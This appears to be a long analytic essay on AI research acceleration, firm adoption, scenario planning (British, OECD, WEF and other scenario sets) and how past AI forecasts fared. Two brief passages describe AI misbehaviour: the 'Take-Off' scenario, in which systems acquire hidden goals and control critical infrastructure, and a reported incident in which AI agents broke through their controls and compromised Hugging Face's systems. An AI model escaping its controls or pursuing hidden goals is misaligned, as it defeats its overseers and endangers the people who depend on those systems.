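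There are still reasons to think METR kept its independence. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it publicly contradicted Anthropic. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration overall.

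### Whether AI caused the acceleration

A change in training methods could produce much the same chart. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and thought reasoning models were the likely cause, though several other curves fitted each measure about as well.

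The blogger nostalgebraist used this history to argue against METR's interpretation. A reply in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, says that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's show no comparable break until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, since agents were then too weak to help much, so Anthropic's doubling may have come from scaling up the same kind of training a year later.

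This is a good objection, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's earlier pace well. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent models gain about 29 points a year on METR's chart. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before October 2025, close to the pace of the whole frontier after reasoning models arrived. If Anthropic's index uses the same scale as Epoch's, which is uncertain, Anthropic was already improving as fast as OpenAI did with reasoning models, and it then nearly doubled that pace.

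A third possibility is that Anthropic gained a lot at once by training a larger family of models, the Mythos line. When dprkay redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos, growth after the jump was still 1.63 times the earlier rate. Estimates of the speed-up also rose as newer models were added to the data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that the estimate was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document Anthropic published with the model in September), 1.7 in the card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 when METR added models Anthropic had not released. If growth had returned to its old pace after a single jump, these estimates should have fallen over time, so some lasting change looks likely, though it is still unclear how much of it AI caused.

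In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, which has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that research plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year.

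Six months of data is weak support for that extrapolation. Companies hand over the most suitable work first, so the remaining three-quarters will probably take longer to hand over. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the overall speedup would be only 1.35-fold by Amdahl's law. The index is a useful record of where people have stepped back from the work, but it can't by itself confirm that research has doubled in pace.

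### OpenAI's smaller estimate

OpenAI published more data than Anthropic and reported much less acceleration. In its report of 18 November, growth on its internal capability index since August 2025 was only 17% above Epoch AI's figure for the whole frontier. OpenAI acknowledges that its models score higher on its own version of the index than on Epoch's, so the 17% slightly overstates the difference.

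But the average may not reflect a recent change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times the May figure. Most of the period since August 2025 came before that increase. Models take months to build, so any benefit from the agents of summer 2026 would appear mainly in 2027 models.

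OpenAI's success rates by task show why so much agent labour might yield so little extra progress. Agents working on their own succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 72% of the time when answering technical questions. They succeeded only 35% of the time when launching a training run, 29% when building environments for training and testing models, and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. If every one of these steps has to happen before a model improves, the slow steps limit how fast models improve.

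People still supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers attributed every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the day of the report, some researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

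An OpenAI staff survey gives a better sense of scale than the usage figures. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's contribution by about 1.7. With λ = 0.5, an illustrative value, a 1.7-fold rise in research input speeds progress by about 30%. That is more than OpenAI's index shows and less than METR's estimate for Anthropic.

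OpenAI then released perplexity scores for several years of its base models, which may show faster progress in pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the series as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then improving sharply from GPT-5.3 through GPT-6.2 to the next internal model. The researcher Toby Ord worries that this pattern is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on little text. The scores also leave out everything that happens after pretraining, including the training that produced reasoning models. The series may be an early sign of acceleration at OpenAI, but it does not show that AI is the cause.

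Both companies' results are consistent with AI having raised the pace of research across the industry by roughly 10% to 50% by late 2026, with Anthropic possibly well ahead of that. The published data are not enough to determine λ and β, which control whether the gain keeps growing. All the index figures come from tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may overstate progress on real work. Naam notes that OpenAI has released more detailed data on real work than Anthropic has.

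Even a constant speed-up would matter a good deal by 2029. At 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch's index would rise 28 points during 2027 and 2028. It would rise 39 points at 1.4 times that pace and 53 at 1.9 times. If five points correspond roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, the 25-point gap between the slowest and fastest cases is five doublings, a 32-fold difference in task length, without counting any further speed-up from feedback.

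### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that even large advances in capability will not speed this up much. They distinguish four stages: inventing new methods, building useful products, first using those products, and slowly reorganising firms and institutions around them. Advances in AI speed up the first stage, but the later ones depend on how quickly people and organisations can change.

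Their argument is strongest where mistakes can cause serious harm. A hospital cannot learn from a benchmark how a system will behave on its own patients. It has to try the system cautiously, study the failures and then extend its use, as the makers of self-driving cars have had to do city by city. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it, although its developer had reported good results. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so a developer cannot collect it in advance to train a model.

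Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust counts of users. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The expert forecast of 18% by 2030 implies at least a fivefold rise in six years. That would be fast for a workplace technology, but more than four-fifths of work hours would still be unassisted.

The main reply is that a sufficiently capable system can help with its own deployment. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but an existing office can take on a new worker with little preparation, because people can read instructions, use software made for other people and ask when they are stuck. An AI system with the same abilities would also need little preparation. It could also write the code that links it to a firm's records, convert old files and teach staff to use it. Past technologies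 could do none of this, so their adoption times are a poor guide to AI's.

The reply is convincing only for the technical part of the delay. An AI system cannot accept legal liability, license itself to practise medicine or release a ministry from a contract that runs to 2029. People also still need to check a capable system's work unless it is reliable. If an agent fails one time in five, and nobody can tell which time without redoing the task, the employer saves very little. A growing gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in real work would therefore tend to keep adoption slow even if capability kept rising.

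New firms can avoid some of these obstacles because they have no old organisation to rebuild. Competition could therefore change software, marketing and customer support quickly, while hospitals, courts and schools change only as fast as their rules allow. An economy-wide forecast of adoption averages over sectors that may behave quite differently, so it is of limited use to anyone who works in just one.

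### What firms have done so far

AI adoption by US firms is growing steadily from a fairly low level. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on an unchanged question in the Census Bureau's business survey. Adding 4 percentage points every eight months would bring the share to about 48% by the end of 2030. New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, with growth fastest in the middle, and fitting one to the same two figures gives about 59% by then. Two figures are weak evidence for either projection. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI for one small job the same as a firm that has rebuilt its operations.

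Large companies are further along in adopting AI, but this has hardly shown up in their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This may be because firms usually pay for a new technology before they benefit from it, but that explanation will become less convincing if adoption keeps rising through 2027 while the share reporting an effect on earnings does not.

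Programming is the best place to look for AI's effects, because AI does it well and programmers were early adopters. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly, so there was no clear increase in software that people wanted.

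Amdahl's law roughly explains the gap. If coding makes up a little over a third of the work behind a release, writing code 2.8 times as fast raises the number of releases by 30%, provided nothing else changes. The rest of the work is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. This calculation treats the largest reported gain in activity as a real gain in coding speed, though some of the extra code may have been worthless. Still, the pattern is similar inside OpenAI, where agents have added a great deal of labour but the pace of progress has so far changed only modestly. In both cases, the next large gain depends on automating the work around the coding.

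A flat average also does not rule out early effects on particular groups, such as young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Employers can stop hiring junior staff long before AI measurably raises national output.

### Four combinations

Research and adoption can each go fast or slowly, which gives four broad situations for about 2030.

| | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast research** | AI does much of the work in many offices, and jobs, firms and rules all change within a few years | A few companies hold extremely capable systems, while most workplaces look much as they did in 2026 |
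| **Slow research** | Systems only moderately better than those of 2026 spread widely, and firms learn to use them well | AI remains a common assistant, with modest effects on output and some disappointed investors |

Fast research with slow adoption is the easiest combination to overlook, because people would see little sign of it in everyday life. It can happen even when customers are not reluctant to adopt AI. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR examined them, and it used its best internal systems to develop their successors. People judging AI by the products on sale would have been some months behind. In this situation, harm from misuse or loss of control could also come before most of the economic benefits.

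Firms could adopt AI quickly even if research slowed. If models stopped improving in 2027, firms would still have years of reorganising to do with the systems they had. Adoption might even speed up, because managers could redesign a process without expecting the next model to make the design obsolete.

The two unknowns depend on each other, so multiplying their separate probabilities would mislead a forecaster. Fast research encourages fast adoption, because better systems are easier to deploy and give firms more reason to use them. Adoption in turn supports research, because revenue from customers pays for more chips. But serious accidents could lead governments to restrict the use of AI while research continued in private. A company convinced that its agents were speeding up research might also keep scarce chips for them and raise prices for everyone else. These pressures would be strongest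 when research was moving fastest, which makes rapid progress in the laboratories a less reliable sign of rapid change elsewhere.

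## Building a set of scenarios

The four combinations of research and adoption already make a small set of scenarios. As O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* explains, a planner using such a grid looks for actions that make sense in all four quadrants instead of betting on one. The planner can also repeat the exercise with other pairs of uncertainties. Two uncertainties are seldom enough for AI, though. A government also has to consider who controls the best systems, whether those systems are secure and whether rival states cooperate. With that many uncertainties, there are soon more combinations than anyone can write or read, so most of the work is cutting them down.

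### From uncertainties to stories

The work starts with a long list of things that could turn out differently. For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), officials used background research and workshops in 2023 to list 27 uncertainties, ranging from whether AI could improve itself to the level of conflict in the world. They consulted more than 70 experts during the project. They then sorted the uncertainties into five groups: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics.

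Only uncertainties that are both important and open should stay on the list. If something is important but nearly settled, every scenario should assume it. In 2023, officials were confident that the leading models would keep improving for a few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the front, so they assumed both in every scenario. Whether an uncertainty is important depends on the decision. For example, the contest between the United States and China matters a great deal to a defence ministry but hardly at all to a school choosing homework software.

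Each remaining uncertainty becomes an axis, and its two ends should be plausible extremes for the chosen date, not the best and worst outcomes imaginable. In the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science scored each axis from 1 to 5. A score of 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and a score of 5 for global cooperation still includes strategic competition and military AI. Written definitions like these matter more than the numbers, because two people can agree on "low adoption" while one pictures software that goes unused and the other pictures daily use with tight limits on what AI may do unsupervised.

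If each axis has two ends, n axes give 2^n combinations, so the British officials' five axes gave 32. The officials called the two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification", but used them to reduce the number of scenarios before restoring the detail.

To remove incoherent combinations, the officials tested each end of each axis against every end of the others. Five axes have ten ends, which makes 40 pairs to check. Rejecting one pair removes every combination that contains it, which is 2^(n−2) combinations for n axes, or 8 of the 32 here. The officials were left with 13 combinations. If they rejected only pairs, they must have rejected at least three, since two pairs could remove at most 16.

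Rejecting a pair of outcomes removes a quarter of the possible futures, so a pair should be rejected only if nobody can write a believable account of how both outcomes came about. Many pairs that look incompatible are just unusual. For example, the 2026 edition links high capability with low global cooperation on the grounds that powerful systems encourage an arms race, but it also says they could frighten governments into cooperating.

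The officials then asked experts to vote on the 13 and kept the five that seemed most diverse and informative. A vote is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for a whole government, but it may favour futures that are interesting to discuss. Someone with a single decision to make can choose better by dropping one of any two scenarios that would lead to the same choice.

Suppose an accounting firm is deciding at the end of 2026 whether to keep hiring 40 graduate trainees a year. It keeps three uncertainties: whether AI can do routine audit work with only occasional checks, whether regulators let firms rely on it, and whether competitors start a price war. That gives eight combinations. The firm thinks regulators would never approve reliance on AI that can't do the work, which removes two. If AI can do the work and regulators allow firms to rely on it, the firm will need fewer trainees with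 or without a price war, so one scenario can cover both cases. If AI can do the work but regulators forbid relying on it, the firm will still need the trainees, and a price war would make them hard to afford, so the cases with and without a price war need separate scenarios.

The last step is to write out each scenario, including the events that lead to it. A combination that looked coherent in a grid may turn out not to be when someone has to explain what happened in 2028. The British officials left out any new action by their own government, because the scenarios were meant to test such actions. For the same reason, an accounting firm should leave its own hiring out of its scenarios.

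### How events changed the British set

The 2026 edition has six axes because officials separated job losses from adoption. Six axes allow 64 combinations, but four of the five new scenarios are rewrites of old ones, so the set seems to come more from the 2023 shortlist than from a new search. In the table, "low" means a score of 1 or 2, "middle" a 3, and "high" a 4 or 5.

| | Capability | Open access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
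|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | low | middle | high | low | low | middle |
| Open Frontier | low | high | low | middle | middle | low |
| Augmented Growth | middle | middle | high | high | low | high |
| Transformation Economy | middle | low | high | high | high | low |
| Take-Off | high | low | low | high | high | low |

The set's best feature is that two of its scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, assume the same AI capability but have very different effects. In both, AI can do most of the work of a remote employee. In Augmented Growth, firms mainly use it to produce more, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, firms mainly use it to replace staff, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Consumer spending falls, much of the profit goes to two American developers, and Britain grows less than in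 Augmented Growth despite adopting more AI.

Events have contradicted the old low scenario, AI Disappoints, more than the others. The web edition of the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, describes an "AI bust" in this scenario in 2025, when investors pull out so quickly that a brief financial crisis follows. Even in 2030, the scenario's AI systems struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision. Investment actually kept growing through 2025, and by early 2026 the best models could complete many software tasks that take people hours. The replacement scenario, Slow Burn, moves the market correction to 2028 and has AI writing nearly all code by 2030.

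An annex to the Government Office for Science's new edition lists the changed scores, which are easy to misread. The low scenario's adoption score fell from 2 to 1, although the new version, Slow Burn, describes more use of AI than its predecessor, AI Disappoints. Similarly, Open Frontier has a capability score of 1, while its predecessor, AI Wild West, had a 3. The scores fell because officials raised the level of progress that counts as slow, not because they had become more pessimistic about AI. The annex also gives Slow Burn a 2 for access where the scenario itself has a 3, so the scores in the scenarios are the ones to use.

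Other changes corrected the 2023 reasoning. Officials raised the adoption score of the old scenario about mass job losses from 3 to 5, because AI cannot displace workers across the economy unless many firms use it. They also merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced systems into Take-Off and lowered the safety score from 4 to 1. In the older version, a system that its maker calls AGI passes the agreed checks but leaves experts uneasy, whereas in Take-Off, systems have acquired hidden goals during training and control significant parts of critical infrastructure.

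Augmented Growth is a new scenario. The 2023 set contained no broadly favourable future, because officials wanted every scenario to give policymakers a problem to solve. The set was therefore good for finding weaknesses but poor for planning how to benefit from AI. A department could have checked a skills programme against all five scenarios without learning whether it would help Britain take advantage of a boom.

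### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published scenarios that differ only in AI capability. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe a stall, slower progress, continued progress and acceleration. They used evidence available up to October 2025, consulted outside experts and concluded that none of the four could be ruled out. The middle column gives their descriptions, and the evidence in the right column combines their findings with later results.

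| Trajectory | What AI can do in 2030 | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Past gains from larger models do not guarantee future ones |
| Slower progress | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions | Chips and good training data may run short |
| Continued progress | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, within limits that people set | The length of software tasks AI can complete has grown steadily since 2019 |
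| Acceleration | Cognitive work at or above human level, including revising its own goals when circumstances change | Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI is helping to improve their models |

The dispute between the first two rows and the last two is partly about what larger models have learned. Models have improved predictably with more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), more data and more computation. These "scaling laws" are patterns in past results, and nobody has shown that they must continue to hold. Some experts think models mostly memorise and recombine what they have read, so that broad knowledge hides weak reasoning and progress will eventually reach a limit. Hobbs and colleagues consider this unresolved, and cite evidence that advanced models do at least some real reasoning. On well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, experts preferred AI output, or judged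 it as good as a professional's, in 47.6% of comparisons. That is hard to explain by memorisation alone, although most jobs are less well specified than these tasks.

How soon AI would reach the OECD's third trajectory, "continued progress", depends on which trend continues. In that trajectory, AI does month-long tasks by 2030, and a working month is about 170 hours. In May 2026, METR measured a level of 3 hours at 80% reliability. If that level doubled every seven months, it would reach 170 hours in about September 2029. On the faster trend since 2023, it would get there in about June 2028. So if the recent pace continued, AI would reach "continued progress" on software tasks well before 2030 and might end the decade closer to "acceleration". But the OECD's description covers a wider range of professional work than METR's tests do, which is a reason not to move the whole trajectory forward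 by a year.

Each trajectory also has two variants, to allow for uneven progress across abilities. Under continued progress, for example, the variants are "forgetful AI" and AI that works only in digital environments. The second limitation would matter far more to a warehouse than to a law firm.

The OECD and British sets differ most in their slowest scenarios. In the OECD's stall, progress largely stops, whereas in the British Slow Burn it slows only after 2028. The difference is small for most departments but large for a pension fund with money in data centres, because a stall in 2027 could remove the reason for building them.

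Placing the trajectories on a single scale also lets a forecaster draw boundaries between them so that exactly one will turn out to be true, and then give each a probability. The British scenarios overlap, so a forecaster cannot do this with them. The OECD's trajectories leave out adoption, security and politics, however, so anyone making a decision has to add those.

### Sets built on two axes

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses two main variables. The first is whether AI-automated research drives rapid progress towards fully autonomous systems, or progress levels off and developers turn to narrower products. The second is whether one actor dominates development or several compete. These variables give only four combinations, but the Centre wrote five scenarios, each with two endings, because its full framework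 includes other factors. The Centre combined the British style of analysis with structured expert discussion, and it does not claim that another team could repeat the process and get the same scenarios.

The Centre's first variable combines how quickly AI improves with how much of the research AI does. But AI could keep improving quickly because companies build more data centres, without AI doing much of the research. That future, which is close to the OECD's "continued progress" scenario, fits neither end of the scale. The second variable is more useful to a government that buys AI from abroad, because the government's bargaining position depends heavily on the number of suppliers.

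The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds its scenarios by crossing progress in AI with how well people develop the skills to use it. In the scenario called Stalled Progress, AI improves steadily but the economy stalls, because workers lack critical skills, firms automate to make up for scarce staff, and the gains go to businesses and places that already have expertise. The OECD's stall scenario has a similar name but rests on nearly the opposite assumption about AI progress.

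The skills axis suits a single employer, who can do little about the skills of a whole workforce. It suits an education ministry less well because the ministry can change those skills through training, and when an axis includes the user's own choices, the user's failures look like bad luck.

Snyder (2026), at the Wharton business school, wrote *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* for business leaders. He started from the previous six months of news, which he thought pointed in very different directions. His first example is the group of AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Starting from recent events keeps a set of scenarios up to date, and a list from 2023 is unlikely to have included that incident. But it can also give too much weight to the most dramatic events. A slow change, such as firms hiring fewer junior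 staff each year, may never make the news but could matter more to a business by 2030.

| Set | Axes | Number | Horizon | Treatment of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Capability, access, safety, use, cooperation | 5 | 2030 | Not predictions; experts judged what was plausible |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | The same themes, with job losses separate | 5 | 2030, with notes on 2040 | Likelihood left out of scope |
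| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD | Pace of capability | 4, with 8 variants | 2030 | None assigned; all four plausible |
| Centre for Future Generations | Pace of progress; concentration of development | 5, with 10 endings | Told year by year | Described as plausible paths |
| World Economic Forum | AI progress; workforce skills | 4 | 2030 | Presented as a way to explore uncertainty |

Wharton's four scenarios also extend to 2030. Of these sets, the OECD's is the easiest to connect with measured trends, and the 2026 British set is the best for finding how a policy could fail. A forecaster can use both by placing the British scenarios within the OECD's trajectories. Slow Burn and Open Frontier fit under slower progress, the next two under continued progress, and Take-Off under acceleration. The British set has no scenario for a stall, so the forecaster has to write one separately.

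### How sets go wrong

A set of scenarios with six axes in effect explores only one if the axes always move together. In the British scenarios, adoption never lags far behind capability. The three scenarios with at least middling capability all have high adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed better systems would be used more, though it accepts that law, culture or limited access could prevent this. None of the five scenarios combines fast research with slow adoption, so readers can't use them to test a plan against that combination. This makes the set inadequate for a cyber-defence agency, though an employment ministry might manage without the missing combination.

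Plotting the scenarios on a grid, two axes at a time, makes this fault easy to find. If they all lie close to a diagonal, the second axis adds little. The remedy is to write at least one scenario for an empty corner, or to record why nobody could make a scenario there believable.

People tend to treat the middle scenario of an ordered set as the forecast, even when nobody offered it as one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models modest, substantial and extreme change in the United States by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. In the substantial scenario, the middle one, GDP rises by 8% by 2030 and cognitive employment falls by 4%. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one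 in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, and the median answers were consistent with the middle scenario. This isn't a good reason to treat that scenario as the expected one, because respondents disagreed widely and a median can fall in the middle even when few people expect the middle outcome. If 45 people in 100 expect modest change, 10 expect substantial change and 45 expect extreme change, the median is "substantial". The survey is useful for learning what the public expects, but it provides little evidence about which scenario is likely.

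When an organisation treats the middle scenario as its forecast, that scenario's numbers usually appear in budgets without its name attached. Using an even number of scenarios helps, as does giving them names that don't form a ranking. The name "Continued progress" has some of the same effect as "middle", because it sounds like what happens if nothing changes.

Some sets of scenarios include no future that would hurt the plan they are meant to test, often because the team that writes them works for the manager who wrote the plan. A software company that intends to sell AI agents might vary the speed of adoption, the price of chips and the strictness of regulation, but assume in every scenario that customers want agents. Its plan would then do well in all of them. When a plan does this at the first attempt, the team should question the scenarios before crediting the plan. It can assume that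 the plan has failed by 2030, write down the most believable reasons, and check whether any scenario includes them.

The British set does this well for the important case of a government that counts on AI to raise growth, because it includes Transformation Economy, where British firms adopt AI rapidly and growth still suffers. It does less well for a government that has invested in AI itself, because AI capabilities improve greatly even in Slow Burn.

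Low scenarios also go out of date faster than high ones while AI is improving. Like AI Disappoints, The Plateau, a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, is already out of date, because in it the models of 2026 still fumble basic reasoning. A planner who tests a decision against a future that can no longer happen may wrongly believe that the cautious case has been covered.

If today's systems can already do more than the low scenario describes for 2030, that scenario needs to be raised. The OECD's stall scenario needs updating too, because it starts from the AI of 2025. In a forecast made at the end of 2026, a stall has to mean a plateau near the level of late 2026, with firms still learning to use the systems they have. The forecast still needs a low scenario, because progress could stop in 2027 however fast it was in 2026.

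### When one detailed story does better

A set of scenarios gives each future a few pages, too few to show the order of events. Some decisions depend mainly on that order. A hospital preparing for a cyberattack needs to know whether its backup systems would fail before its staff noticed the intrusion, and it cannot learn this from a score on a security axis.

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's small research group, works this way. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a single month-by-month story with two endings, which people in Washington and inside AI companies argued over. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the group followed it on 9 July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for how humanity could avoid catastrophe, which the group calls a strategic scenario rather than a prediction. This resembles backcasting, in which planners describe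 a future they want and work backwards to the steps that could lead to it. A single story suits this purpose because anyone proposing a plan has to show that its steps fit together.

Writing a detailed scenario forces the writer to answer questions that a grid would leave out. According to Qubit, Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research. He then asked how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, or about one month. A show of hands is weak evidence about what companies would do, but anyone whose safety plan needs six months of caution can learn from it where the plan is most likely to fail. They could not have learned that from a "low cooperation" score.

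Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. If a story needs ten developments, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 11%, but readers tend to remember how reasonable each step seemed. Readers who see only one story also have nothing to compare it with, so they argue about whether it is right instead of asking what they would do if it were wrong.

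For most decisions over two to five years, a set of scenarios should come first, because it shows which futures call for different choices. It then makes sense to write out, month by month, the scenario in which the plan does worst. The accounting firm, for example, would do this for the price war in which regulators still forbid it to rely on AI, and find the month when it could no longer pay its trainees.

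## How earlier short-range AI forecasts turned out

Past AI forecasts over similar periods can help in assigning probabilities to scenarios. For many forecasts from 2022 to 2025, the dates have passed or events have overtaken them. Most underestimated what AI systems could do and how much money they would bring in, but some of the best-known, mainly from company executives, predicted too much too soon.

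### Benchmarks and revenue

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compares several groups' forecasts, including his own, with the results of the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

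After joining the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, Todd forecast the best scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers software can check. He predicted 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, and he reports that it reached 94% by September 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. The survey's 421 respondents were mostly early in AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

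| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3 model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
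| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents forecast most benchmarks well but revenue badly. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, which was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even from the correct figure. Forecasts for the following year were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

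Superforecasters also did poorly on AI in a tournament that began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 169 superforecasters and subject experts on the first 38 questions to be resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

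But across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about green hydrogen, expecting it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. The typical individual did no better overall than an algorithm that simply extended each trend.

The evidence from LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that there were only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had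 already solved three between them. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, but three more correct answers would account for the difference.

### Open problems in mathematics

Almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress in research mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure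 fantasy".

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the result shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". Outsiders have partly checked it. OpenAI supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

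The next month OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it produced manuscripts on about one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three, all from the group without Lean proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, says claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt should be treated as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. His objection is to the account of how the model worked, which doesn't determine whether a proof is correct.

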